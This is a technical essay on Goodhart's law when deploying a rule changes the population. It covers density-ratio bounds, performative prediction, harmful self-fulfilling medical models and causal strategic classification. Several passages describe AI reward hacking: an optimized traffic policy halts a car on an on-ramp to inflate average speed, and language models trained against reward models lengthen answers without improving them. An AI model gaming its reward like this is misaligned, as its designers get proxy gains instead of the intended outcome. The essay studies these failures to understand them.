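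A cap on w fails in the same way if the lender applies it to the old population. Suppose 1% of applicants in the reference population have forged good scores and none of them repay. A lender who accepts the better half of applicants would expect at most 2 × 1% = 2% of the accepted group to be forgers. If another 40% of applicants, all from the rejected half, then forge good scores, forgers make up 46% of the accepted group. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds relative to the new population, in which 41% of applicants have forged scores, but the lender wanted a guarantee relative to the old one.

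The size of g depends partly on what applicants know. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a proxy secret from the people it is used to judge, though Garrabrant doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy also doesn't help the windmill planner, because windmills slow the wind whether or not anyone has announced the plan.

### Splitting the change into three parts

Call the population that results once the rule is in use the induced distribution, D. The lender selects from D, so the density ratio for that selection is w_D = dQ/dD. Applying the covariance identity to D gives

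E_Q[V] = E_D[V] + Cov_D(w_D, V)

Let w₀ be the ratio that the same rule would have produced on P₀. Subtracting E₀[V] from both sides, then adding and subtracting Cov₀(w₀, V), gives

E_Q[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(w₀, V) + [Cov_D(w_D, V) − Cov₀(w₀, V)] + (E_D[V] − E₀[V])

- Cov₀(w₀, V) is the predicted gain, calculated as if the population would stay the same.
- Cov_D(w_D, V) − Cov₀(w₀, V) is the change in the covariance. It measures how much less (or more) the selection achieves in the new population.
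- E_D[V] − E₀[V] is the shift in the population mean, which includes people the lender rejects.

If everyone in the group games the score, the three parts sum to 0.30 − 0.356 + 0 = −0.056. The predicted gain of 0.30 was correct for P₀ and the population mean did not change, so the whole loss came from the covariance.

The last part becomes positive when people really improve. Suppose a share of the same 40% respond by getting their finances in order, so that they both score well and repay. The table compares this with gaming.

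| Response among the 40% | Share accepted | Repayment rate if accepted | Predicted gain | Change in covariance | Shift in mean | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half game | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.07 |
| All game | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Half improve | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| All improve | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

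The covariance falls by nearly as much when everyone improves as when everyone games. In both cases the score ends up slightly negatively correlated with repayment, because the only people left with bad scores are the 10% who repay anyway. A lender who checks only whether the score still predicts repayment would conclude that it had failed in both cases, even though it helped raise the population's repayment rate from 0.5 to 0.9 when everyone improved.

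In practice, responses are likely to be mixed. If all of the 40% respond and a share s of them actually improve, accepted borrowers repay at a rate of (0.4 + 0.4s)/0.9. This exceeds the reference rate of 0.5 when s is above 0.125, but it reaches the 0.8 that the lender predicted only if s is at least 0.8.

The population mean can also fall. Windmills that slow the wind across a whole region lower the average value of every site in it, including sites without windmills. Gaming has the same effect if people pay for better scores with money they needed for repayments.

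The split into covariate and outcome shift gives less detail here. If the score is the only recorded variable, the covariate part equals the predicted gain, and the outcome part is the sum of the change in the covariance and the shift in the mean. The outcome part is −0.356 for full gaming and +0.089 for full improvement. From these figures, the lender can see how accepted borrowers performed relative to the prediction, but not whether the population got better.

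The three-part split is an accounting identity, so it always holds, but its parts can be hard to estimate. A lender can estimate the predicted gain before using the rule and can later observe the repayment rate among accepted borrowers. Separating the other two parts requires the repayment rate in all of D, but the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lending to a small random sample of them would let the lender estimate that rate.

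### Cases the reference distribution does not contain

So far, every kind of borrower in the induced distribution also existed in the reference distribution. Density ratios stop working altogether when that isn't true.

In the simplest example, everyone in a population has a score of exactly 0 and then raises it to 0.01. The original distribution assigns probability zero to 0.01, so no density ratio exists, and by convention the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite. They would also be infinite if everyone had moved to 1,000, or if only one person in a million had moved to 0.01. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, differs across these three cases.

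Because the divergence is infinite whenever a policy takes state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, density ratios are far too strict about small, harmless moves. But an infinite divergence is reasonable when a developer knows nothing about the goal in new cases. Liu and colleagues point out that their assumptions about the true reward (its mean, its variance and its correlation with the proxy) don't restrict its value on unvisited pairs, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. To bound it, a developer needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the goal can change as the score changes.

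*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's lost performance into three terms, one for a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes and two for changes in the inputs. The same limit applies to this measurement, because an analyst can estimate the changed relationship only for inputs that occur both before and after the shift. When the two sets of inputs overlap too little, the old data may be of no use and the analyst may have to collect and label new data.

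If the lender rounds scores to the nearest tenth, 0 and 0.01 become the same score and the ratio is 1. But the lender must then assume that people in the same band repay at the same rate as before, and that assumption failed when the clerk edited the files. Coarser records make it less likely that some cases have no counterpart in P₀, but more likely that the distribution of outcomes given those records has changed.

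Either failure can occur with the cobra bounty. If people were already breeding cobras before the bounty but nobody recorded it, a ratio computed on the recorded variables does not capture the change. If nobody bred cobras before the bounty, farmed carcasses have zero probability under the reference distribution, so the ratio is undefined.

### Could a fuller description of the state solve the problem?

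A defender of the fixed-reference results could reply that the lender in these examples simply uses too few variables, and that the old theorems apply unchanged once someone records how each score came about, what applicants know and how the market responds. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* argues more broadly that someone who knows all the relevant facts about how interventions, target and measurements are related can, in principle, work out the best intervention. If so, Goodhart problems come only from ignorance and limited computation.

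Theorem 5.1 applies to any two distributions, whatever made them differ, as long as the new one adds no new kinds of case. When everyone in the loan example games the score, χ² on the pair (U, V) is 2.58, and the theorem gives a lower bound of −0.47 standard deviations on the change. The actual change is −0.11, so the bound holds.

Occupancy measures already include a good deal of feedback. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the proxy is average speed. A policy that optimizes it without a penalty permanently stops a self-driving car on the on-ramp, which keeps the highway moving fast but traps every car behind it. The trapped cars are part of the state, so the occupancy measure includes the jam the policy caused. This works because the simulator's rules for what follows each state and action are the same under the optimized policy and the reference policy.

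An example in their appendix shows how much this feedback can matter. An agent in a good state can stay there or move permanently to a bad state that the proxy rates highly. At each step in the good state, the base policy leaves with 1% probability and the new policy with 2%. The two policies' actions barely differ, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every penalty in a broad class based only on action probabilities, there is an environment of this kind where some policy beats the base policy on the penalized proxy but does worse on the true reward.

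The loan example can also be repaired, up to a point. In the version where one in a hundred reference applicants had a forged score, suppose the lender records which scores are forged. The repayment rate is 0.82 for people with genuine good scores and zero for people with forged ones, both before and after the forging spreads. Once everyone in the group has forged a score, 54% of accepted borrowers have genuine scores and 46% have forged ones. Reweighting the reference data to match these shares predicts a repayment rate of 0.44, which is the actual rate.

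But this repair works only if the lender knows to record forgery, can detect it reliably, has seen it before, and knows how common it will become.

### What a fuller description leaves open

A lender who could tell which scores were forged would reject them, so the variable needed to correct the calculation is often hidden. Majka and colleagues find that training a model without accounting for the causal structure, which can include hidden variables, leads to misalignment between the proxy and the goal.

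A lender who treats the whole market as the state and the lending rule as the action doesn't have to list each applicant's tricks, but then the ratio doesn't exist for the states that matter, those in which applicants know the rule and have adapted to it. These states never occurred in the reference data, which come from a market where nobody had announced the rule.

Where the ratio does exist, the worst-case bound may be too weak to use. With 1% forgeries in the reference distribution and forgery recorded, χ² after full gaming is about 20. Theorem 5.1 then gives a lower bound of −4.3 standard deviations, although a repayment rate that starts at 0.5 can't fall by more than one standard deviation. The bound is more useful for the pair (U, V), where it guarantees a gain until g reaches about 0.45, but accepted borrowers actually repay at more than the reference rate until g reaches 0.75.

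A chi-squared limit in AI alignment prevents the new policy from being exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state. A commenter on the forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* therefore expects such a limit to be useful only if the reference policy is already capable.

Timing is a separate difficulty. An agent that quantilizes over its own actions knows the cap on w in advance because it chooses the cap, but nobody chooses how applicants respond. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm estimates the ratio in every training round by running the current policy and the base policy, then training a neural network to tell the two sets of data apart. In the glucose simulator, this meant 500 rounds with 100,000 samples each, and the network's estimates were close to the exact ratios. Testing a dangerous policy on a simulated patient harms no one, but a lender has to announce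 its rule to real applicants before finding out how many will game it.

Their estimate of χ² also discards the highest and lowest 1% of values, to keep outliers from destabilizing training. This is sensible for training, but it makes the estimate bad at detecting rare failures. If the new policy spends 1% of its time on cases that have become 1,000 times as likely, those cases add about 10 to χ², and trimming can remove that entire contribution.

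Theorem 5.1 also treats the proxy as a single fixed function, while developers often refit theirs to new data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward with a small enough average error on the base policy's data is correlated with the true reward on that data. Refitting to the induced distribution D would therefore establish a correlation on D, and any new guarantee would be relative to D. Refitting would not recover what the lender lost when D replaced P₀. The refit can also go wrong because the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. They all have a good score, so the score doesn't vary among them and its correlation with repayment is undefined.

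Finally, the guarantees use the base policy as a fallback. Laidlaw and colleagues reason that if an optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy, the designer may be better off using the base policy. This is always possible in a simulator, because every run starts from the same initial conditions, and their algorithm collects fresh base-policy data in each round. A lender who withdraws a rule still faces the population that the rule changed. Suppose a tenth of all applicants used to repay but spent so much on better scores that they now default. The repayment rate across all applicants falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so lending without scores would now yield 0.4, not the 0.5 that Theorem 5.1 takes as its baseline.

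## Distribution maps: letting the population depend on the deployed rule

In the loan example, the induced distribution D was the population that one rule produces. A lender who is still choosing a rule needs to know what population each candidate would produce. We write θ for the deployed rule, including how strongly the lender applies it, and D(θ) for the population that results from deploying it. The distribution map is the function that takes each θ to D(θ). The reference distribution P₀ is D(0).

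Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this map into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic on a road can instead become less accurate, because drivers switch to that road and fill it. In their set-up, θ is the list of a prediction model's parameters, and each case z drawn from D(θ) consists of a person's features and outcome.

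Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) as the distribution that results from do(θ), an intervention that sets the model's parameters in some underlying causal graph. This is causal Goodhart in the second sense. The windmill planner's wind map accurately describes D(0), but the decision about where to build depends on D(θ).

The map gives the population that each rule produces but leaves out the mechanism, such as gaming or real improvement. It also has no memory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that deploying the same rule must give the same population at any time. Describing a population that stays changed after the lender withdraws the rule requires a richer model.

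### Stable rules and optimal rules

Once the population depends on the rule, "the best rule" can mean two things. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of rule θ on case z, for instance its squared prediction error. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the population it induces:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ℓ(z; θ)]

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. A rule θ_S is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on its own induced population:

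E_D(θ_S)[ℓ(z; θ_S)] ≤ E_D(θ_S)[ℓ(z; θ)] for every θ

So optimality compares every rule on the population that rule would induce, and stability compares all of them on the population that already exists.

Stability matters because of how developers usually deal with changing data, which is to retrain. In repeated risk minimization, a developer deploys a rule, waits for the population to respond, fits the best rule to the new data and deploys that:

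θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E_D(θₜ)[ℓ(z; θ)]

A stable rule is one that this procedure returns unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The rule predicts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. Here μ is how much the feature matters when θ is zero, and ε is how strongly the predictions push outcomes in the predicted direction.

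Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. At θ = 0 the rule predicts 1/2 for everyone, and success rates are 70% for X = +1 and 30% for X = −1. The best rule for that population, the static solution, is θ = 0.20. Deploying it raises the feature's effect to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.22, so retraining gives θ = 0.22, and retraining again gives 0.222. The sequence approaches the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.2222.

The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, above the stable value. In the population this rule induces, the feature's actual effect is only 0.225, so the optimal rule exaggerates the difference between the groups. It still has a lower loss than the stable rule (0.2000 against 0.2006) because the exaggeration drives the two groups' success rates further apart, and outcomes with probabilities nearer 0 or 1 are easier to predict.

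Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". Moving from the stable point to the optimum raises the loss on the existing population by 0.0008, but the resulting change in the population lowers the loss by 0.0014.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised an early version of this problem in 1928, when he argued that an influential economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true when published, exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, the curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

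A developer can check stability with data from a single deployment. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other rule would perform on the population it would produce, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a developer collects there never count against the rule, even if a much better rule exists.

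### Measuring how far a population moves

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the population responds. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response by the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, because a density ratio can fail to exist even when people barely move. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels.

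If everyone's score moves from 0 to 0.01, the distance is 0.01. If everyone's score moves from 0 to 1,000, the distance is 1,000. If one person in a million moves from 0 to 0.01 and the rest stay at 0, the distance is 0.00000001.

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of rules,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

In words, a small change to the rule can't move the population far. Perdomo and colleagues verify this for a simulated loan market in which each applicant shifts their features from x to x − εθ. Under two different rules, the same applicant lands at points exactly ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so the map is ε-sensitive even if the two populations have no point in common. In the coin example, changing θ to θ′ changes the outcome for a fraction ε|θ − θ′| of each group. Each changed outcome counts as a distance of 1, so the ε in this example is also the map's sensitivity.

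The distance also limits what can happen to averages. If a quantity V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases, then

|E_D(θ)[V] − E₀[V]| ≤ Lε‖θ‖

This follows from a standard duality theorem, and unlike the density-ratio bounds it covers cases that P₀ doesn't contain. But it requires V to have a finite L, which rules out a goal that drops suddenly at some threshold. A chi-squared limit doesn't restrict how abruptly the goal changes. The distance also depends on units. Recording a feature in cents instead of dollars multiplies its contribution by 100, so someone has to decide which differences between people matter.

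### When retraining settles

The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* has three conditions.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth, meaning that its slope in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in either θ or the data.
- The map is ε-sensitive, with ε < γ/β.

There is then exactly one stable rule, and repeated risk minimization converges to it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

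If two rules are a distance d apart, their populations are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Each slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, so the two minima are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining therefore brings any two starting rules closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. In the coin example β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is 0.1. Retraining from θ = 0 shrinks the distance to the stable point from 0.222 to 0.022 and then to 0.002.

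A second theorem bounds the distance between a stable rule and an optimal one by 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. For the coin, with θ ranging from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.028.

Each condition is necessary. Without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the population responds. If the population responds too strongly, retraining can move away from a stable rule. For example, if a rule θ predicts a single number and the outcome is 3 − 2θ, then θ = 1 is stable, but retraining from 1.1 gives 0.8, then 1.4, then 0.2. If the distribution map is discontinuous, there may be no stable rule. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and the prediction is wrong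 every time.

In simulations based on credit records for 18,357 people, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The applicants' responses were simulated, so the results don't measure how sensitive real loan markets are.

Where retraining fails to find a stable rule, a cleverer method is unlikely to succeed in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small margin, finding an approximately stable rule is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The result holds even for a squared loss and a population that shifts linearly with the rule. It concerns the worst case with many parameters,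 so particular problems may still be easy. A developer could also penalize large parameters to raise γ until retraining is guaranteed to converge, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the equilibria worth finding.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the developer randomize. An online algorithm updates its rule after each new case, and it has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. They prove that for any no-regret algorithm, choosing at random among all the rules it has deployed so far is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. The theorem requires a bounded loss but assumes nothing about how the population responds, so it covers maps that jump. They report such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood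 of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted probability below which schools offer help.

In the example with no stable rule, the remedy is to train on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. If the first rule is 0, the next rules are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching the optimum of 1/2. The loss approaches 0.25, whereas ordinary retraining has a loss of 1 in every round.

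But regret compares the deployed rules with alternatives on the data that the deployed rules produced, so it doesn't account for the better population an alternative might have induced. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in some worst-case examples, stable solutions have the highest performative risk of any rule. They also argue that their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is right in the sense that the developer ends up with no reason to keep changing the rule, but the people it is applied to may still be worse off.

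### What happens to the people being predicted

Suppose whoever deploys the coin rule cares about the success rate of the group with X = −1. That rate is 0.3 − 0.1θ.

| Rule | θ | Loss on its own population | Success rate, X = +1 | Success rate, X = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Static solution | 0.200 | 0.2020 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 0.2006 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
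| Optimum | 0.250 | 0.2000 | 0.725 | 0.275 |

Every improvement in prediction leaves the group with X = −1 worse off. If the two groups are the same size, the other group's gain offsets this loss and the overall success rate stays the same. If three quarters of people have X = −1, the overall rate falls from 0.400 at θ = 0 to 0.388 at the optimum.

The optimal rule also leaves the group slightly worse off than the stable rule when predictions are not self-fulfilling. If ε = −0.1, people with poor predictions receive help, and the stable point is 0.182 and the optimum 0.167. Both rules now benefit the group, but its success rate is 0.318 at the stable point and 0.317 at the optimum. Help brings the two groups' success rates closer to 1/2, which makes outcomes harder to predict. The optimal rule therefore distinguishes less between the groups, so people with poor predictions receive less help.

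In Goodhart's terms, the prediction loss is the proxy and the group's success rate is the goal. Performative stability and performative optimality are both defined by the proxy on the induced population. This avoids the mistake of evaluating a rule on P₀, but neither criterion measures whether a low loss goes with a good outcome. Studying a goal V requires adding it separately, as E_D(θ)[V], and tracking how it changes with θ.

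If the developer can observe V for everyone and uses the goal itself as the loss, the performative optimum is by definition the best rule for the goal, but retraining still won't find it. The success rate of the X = −1 group depends on the rule only through the population, so all rules score the same on any existing population, and every rule is stable, including the worst one.

Kehrenberg and colleagues count two of their examples as cases of Goodhart's law: loan applicants who change their finances to suit a credit model, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. But they deny that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law, because a population can change without deliberate manipulation, as when a navigation system congests the route it recommends. This argument works against a narrow reading of the law, in which people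 must be gaming something. The congested route is much like the windmills, however, and causal Goodhart includes both. A better reason to distinguish the two ideas is that Goodhart's law is about two quantities, a proxy and a goal, while the basic theory of performative prediction has only one, the loss.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The gap between loss and goal is especially serious in medicine, where clinicians use predictions to decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond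 better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

An example with invented figures shows how this changes the data. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Treatment raises survival from 55% to 60% in the first group and from 20% to 40% in the second. The centre used to treat everyone and now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. The table gives the squared loss and AUC of a model that predicts each group's survival correctly. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counted as half. Under both policies, the model predicts higher survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

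| Who gets treatment | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | Squared loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.240 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 55% | 40% | 47.5% | 0.244 | 0.58 |
| No one | 55% | 20% | 37.5% | 0.204 | 0.69 |

The model's first version correctly predicts 60% and 40%. Once the centre acts on it, overall survival drops by ten percentage points, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. If the centre then retrains the model on the new outcomes, it predicts 60% and 20%, which leads to the same treatment decisions. The retrained model is performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, because no other pair of predictions used with the same 50% threshold has a lower squared loss on the population it induces. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have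 avoided just as many treatments and lowered overall survival by 2.5 percentage points, but this policy has the worst loss and the worst AUC in the table.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a substantial class. Their theorem concerns a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Whether a rise in AUC after deployment indicates harm depends on which of these the hospital did and on whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. A rise indicates harm in two of the four combinations and benefit in the other two. In their simulations, harmful models raised the AUC without extreme treatment effects, in some cases by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so the work shows that accuracy can't certify a clinical model, but not how often hospitals have made this mistake. They do point to a practice with the right ingredients: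 doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 40% chance of the outcome, 40% go on to have it. In a second result, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome. Either treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. The retrained radiotherapy model is calibrated on the data its own use produced, but not on the earlier data. A hospital that looks only at current data can't distinguish it from a model that was calibrated both before and after deployment.

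Withholding treatment can also stop doctors from learning whether it would help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to help those patients, the hospital would have no treated cases to learn this from. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it came about. For example, a patient may die because doctors withheld a treatment that would have failed anyway. D(θ) is then the same as if they had treated the patient, so a distribution map over features and outcomes doesn't capture how the death came about.

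### Publishing one rule and using another

So far, people have responded to the same rule that the institution uses. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. A bank might publish a simple credit model for applicants to try out, and make its decisions with a different, secret one. If θ_D is the published rule and θ_M the one in use, the bank's loss is

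E_D(θ_D)[ℓ(z; θ_M)]

They retell the coin example with repayment as the outcome. The bank's best strategy is to publish θ_D = 1 and use θ_M = μ + ε. With the figures above, θ_M is 0.30 and the loss is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at the ordinary optimum. The repayment rate of the X = −1 group falls to 0.200. Publishing θ_D = 1 would be strange, since it means predicting repayment probabilities of 150% and −50%. If the published probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, the bank's best strategy is to publish θ_D = 0.5 and use θ_M = 0.25. The loss is then 0.1875, and the group's repayment rate is 0.250, still lower than under any honest rule considered so far.

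For strongly convex losses, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that an institution can lower its loss by deceiving people whenever the performative optimum isn't stable. The bank can publish the optimal rule, let the population respond, and secretly use whichever rule fits that population best. In the coin example, this means publishing 0.25 and using 0.225. The gain is tiny here, but an institution at the performative optimum generally has some incentive to mislead people. This differs from Garrabrant's suggestion of keeping the metric secret, because the published rule still changes the population.

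Deceiving people too blatantly could drive them away, so Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues add a "deception cost" that grows with the distance between the two rules. They conclude that institutions that impose this cost on themselves still don't protect users adequately, and they call for regulating what institutions disclose. They also use the deception cost as a proxy for harm to users. This proxy is open to the same objection as the prediction loss. A bank that publishes exactly the rule it uses has a deception cost of zero, yet at the stable point the X = −1 group repays 27.8% of the time instead of 30%.

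## Causal graphs that separate gaming from improvement

A distribution map gives the population that results from each rule but doesn't explain why. Suppose repayments rise after a lender publishes a score based on savings and phone use. The map records the rise but not whether savings or phone use caused it, so the lender can't predict what would happen under a rule it hasn't tried. A structural causal model represents these causal links with an equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and random noise.

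### Adding the deployed rule to the graph

Let A be what people do in response to the rule, and B their circumstances, some of which the lender never sees. The model then has three equations:

A = r(θ, B)

U = f(θ, A, B)

V = g(θ, A, B)

The rule θ affects the proxy U directly, because it determines how the lender turns features into a score. It affects the goal V directly when the decision changes the outcome, for example if a high interest rate causes a default. It also affects both U and V indirectly, by changing how people act. An action that raises both U and V is improvement, and one that raises only U is gaming.

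To predict the effect of a new rule, the lender changes θ and recomputes everything else with the same r, f and g. On this view, the windmills didn't change the planner's causal diagram. Mateusz argues in *Goodhart Typology*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, that intervening on a diagram's nodes can't change the diagram. If it seems to, the relationships depended on something the diagram left out, such as the number of windmills.

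*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) uses a similar graph for AI systems, with θ as the agent's parameters and arrows from θ to both proxy and goal. It distinguishes tampering, in which the agent changes how proxy and goal are related, from outside changes. It also treats adversarial Goodhart as a way of exploiting the other mechanisms rather than as a separate mechanism. This avoids the difficulty with Manheim and Garrabrant's types, which depend on who causes the collapse.

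### The three causal subtypes as equations

Manheim and Garrabrant describe their three interventions mostly in words, but each has a simple linear version. In the table, every variable starts with mean zero, and the noise terms ε are independent of each other and of the causes.

| Intervention | Equations before it | Cov(U, V) before | Cov(U, V) after | Change in mean of U | Change in mean of V |
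|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a shared cause, X = x | U = aX + ε₁, V = bX + ε₂ | ab · Var(X) | 0 | ax | bx |
| Fix an intermediary, X = x | X = aV + ε₁, U = bX + ε₂ | ab · Var(V) | 0 | bx | 0 |
| Fix the metric, U = u | U = cV + ε₁ | c · Var(V) | 0 | u | 0 |

The covariance vanishes in every row, but the goal changes only when the regulator fixes a shared cause. A partial intervention only reduces the covariance. If a teacher replaces a random fraction q of the grades with the same mark, the covariance between grades and learning shrinks to 1 − q times its old value.

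Adding a constant δ to every student's intermediary X raises the metric by bδ and leaves the goal unchanged, but the covariance between metric and goal stays the same. The students keep their ranking, and a regulator who checks only the correlation will find nothing wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests a machine-learning example of a shared cause. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no better. The paper expects this to look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. But the equations suggest that picking the longest of several existing answers would still favour informative ones and so raise average quality, and that quality stops rising with length only when training teaches the language model to write longer answers that are no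 more informative.

### When people choose their own effort

So far the regulator has set the variables. Under a published rule, people decide for themselves what to change, based on what the rule rewards and how much money or effort each change takes.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on monthly savings and on the number of text messages they send, with weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂). Applicants put effort e = (e₁, e₂) into the two features, and each unit of effort raises its feature by one unit. They choose e to maximize

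θ · e − ½ eᵀCe

where C is a symmetric matrix of costs that makes any effort expensive to some degree. The derivative is θ − Ce, and setting it to zero gives

e = C⁻¹θ

The proxy therefore rises by θ · e = θᵀC⁻¹θ. If β is the vector of the features' causal effects on the goal, the goal changes by β · e = βᵀC⁻¹θ. The proxy rises under every rule except θ = 0, but the goal can rise, fall or stay the same.

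Let β = (1, 0), so that saving helps people repay and texting has no effect on repayment. Let C = diag(1, 0.25), so that texting takes a quarter as much effort as saving.

| Weights on savings and texts | Effort | Proxy gain | Goal gain | Cost to each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mixed rule raises the proxy more and the goal half as much, because applicants put most of their effort into texting. Their total effort costs 0.625, which is more than the increase in the goal.

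A lender could easily learn the mixed rule from good data. If savings and texts had always risen and fallen together, any two weights adding up to 1 would have predicted repayment equally well. Ridge regression, a common method that penalizes the sum of squared weights, would then split the weight almost evenly.

In this example, the lender also can't learn from a distribution map whether saving or texting causes the gain. If texting had a causal effect of 0.25 and saving had none, the mixed rule would produce the same efforts and goal gain of 0.5, but switching to θ = (1, 0) would yield no gain instead of a gain of 1.

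### Rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification. Much of the early work assumed that people's outcomes stay the same when they change their features, so it treated every response as gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption for yes-or-no decisions. It sorts features into causal, non-causal and unobserved, and its learning algorithm has to anticipate both how people will change their features and how their outcomes will change as a result.

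Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the change in the average outcome when people respond to a rule. A rule incentivizes improvement if this change is positive, and gaming otherwise. This definition is too coarse to distinguish the two rules in the table. Both count as incentivizing improvement, although the mixed rule gets four fifths of its proxy gain from text messages.

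Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on open-source contributions. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. With normally distributed variables and linear effects, the causal graphs for these two explanations can generate exactly the same data. If contributions and skill have a correlation of 0.6, persuading everyone to contribute one standard deviation more raises skill by 0.6 standard deviations if contributing builds skill, and has no effect on skill if skilled people just contribute more.

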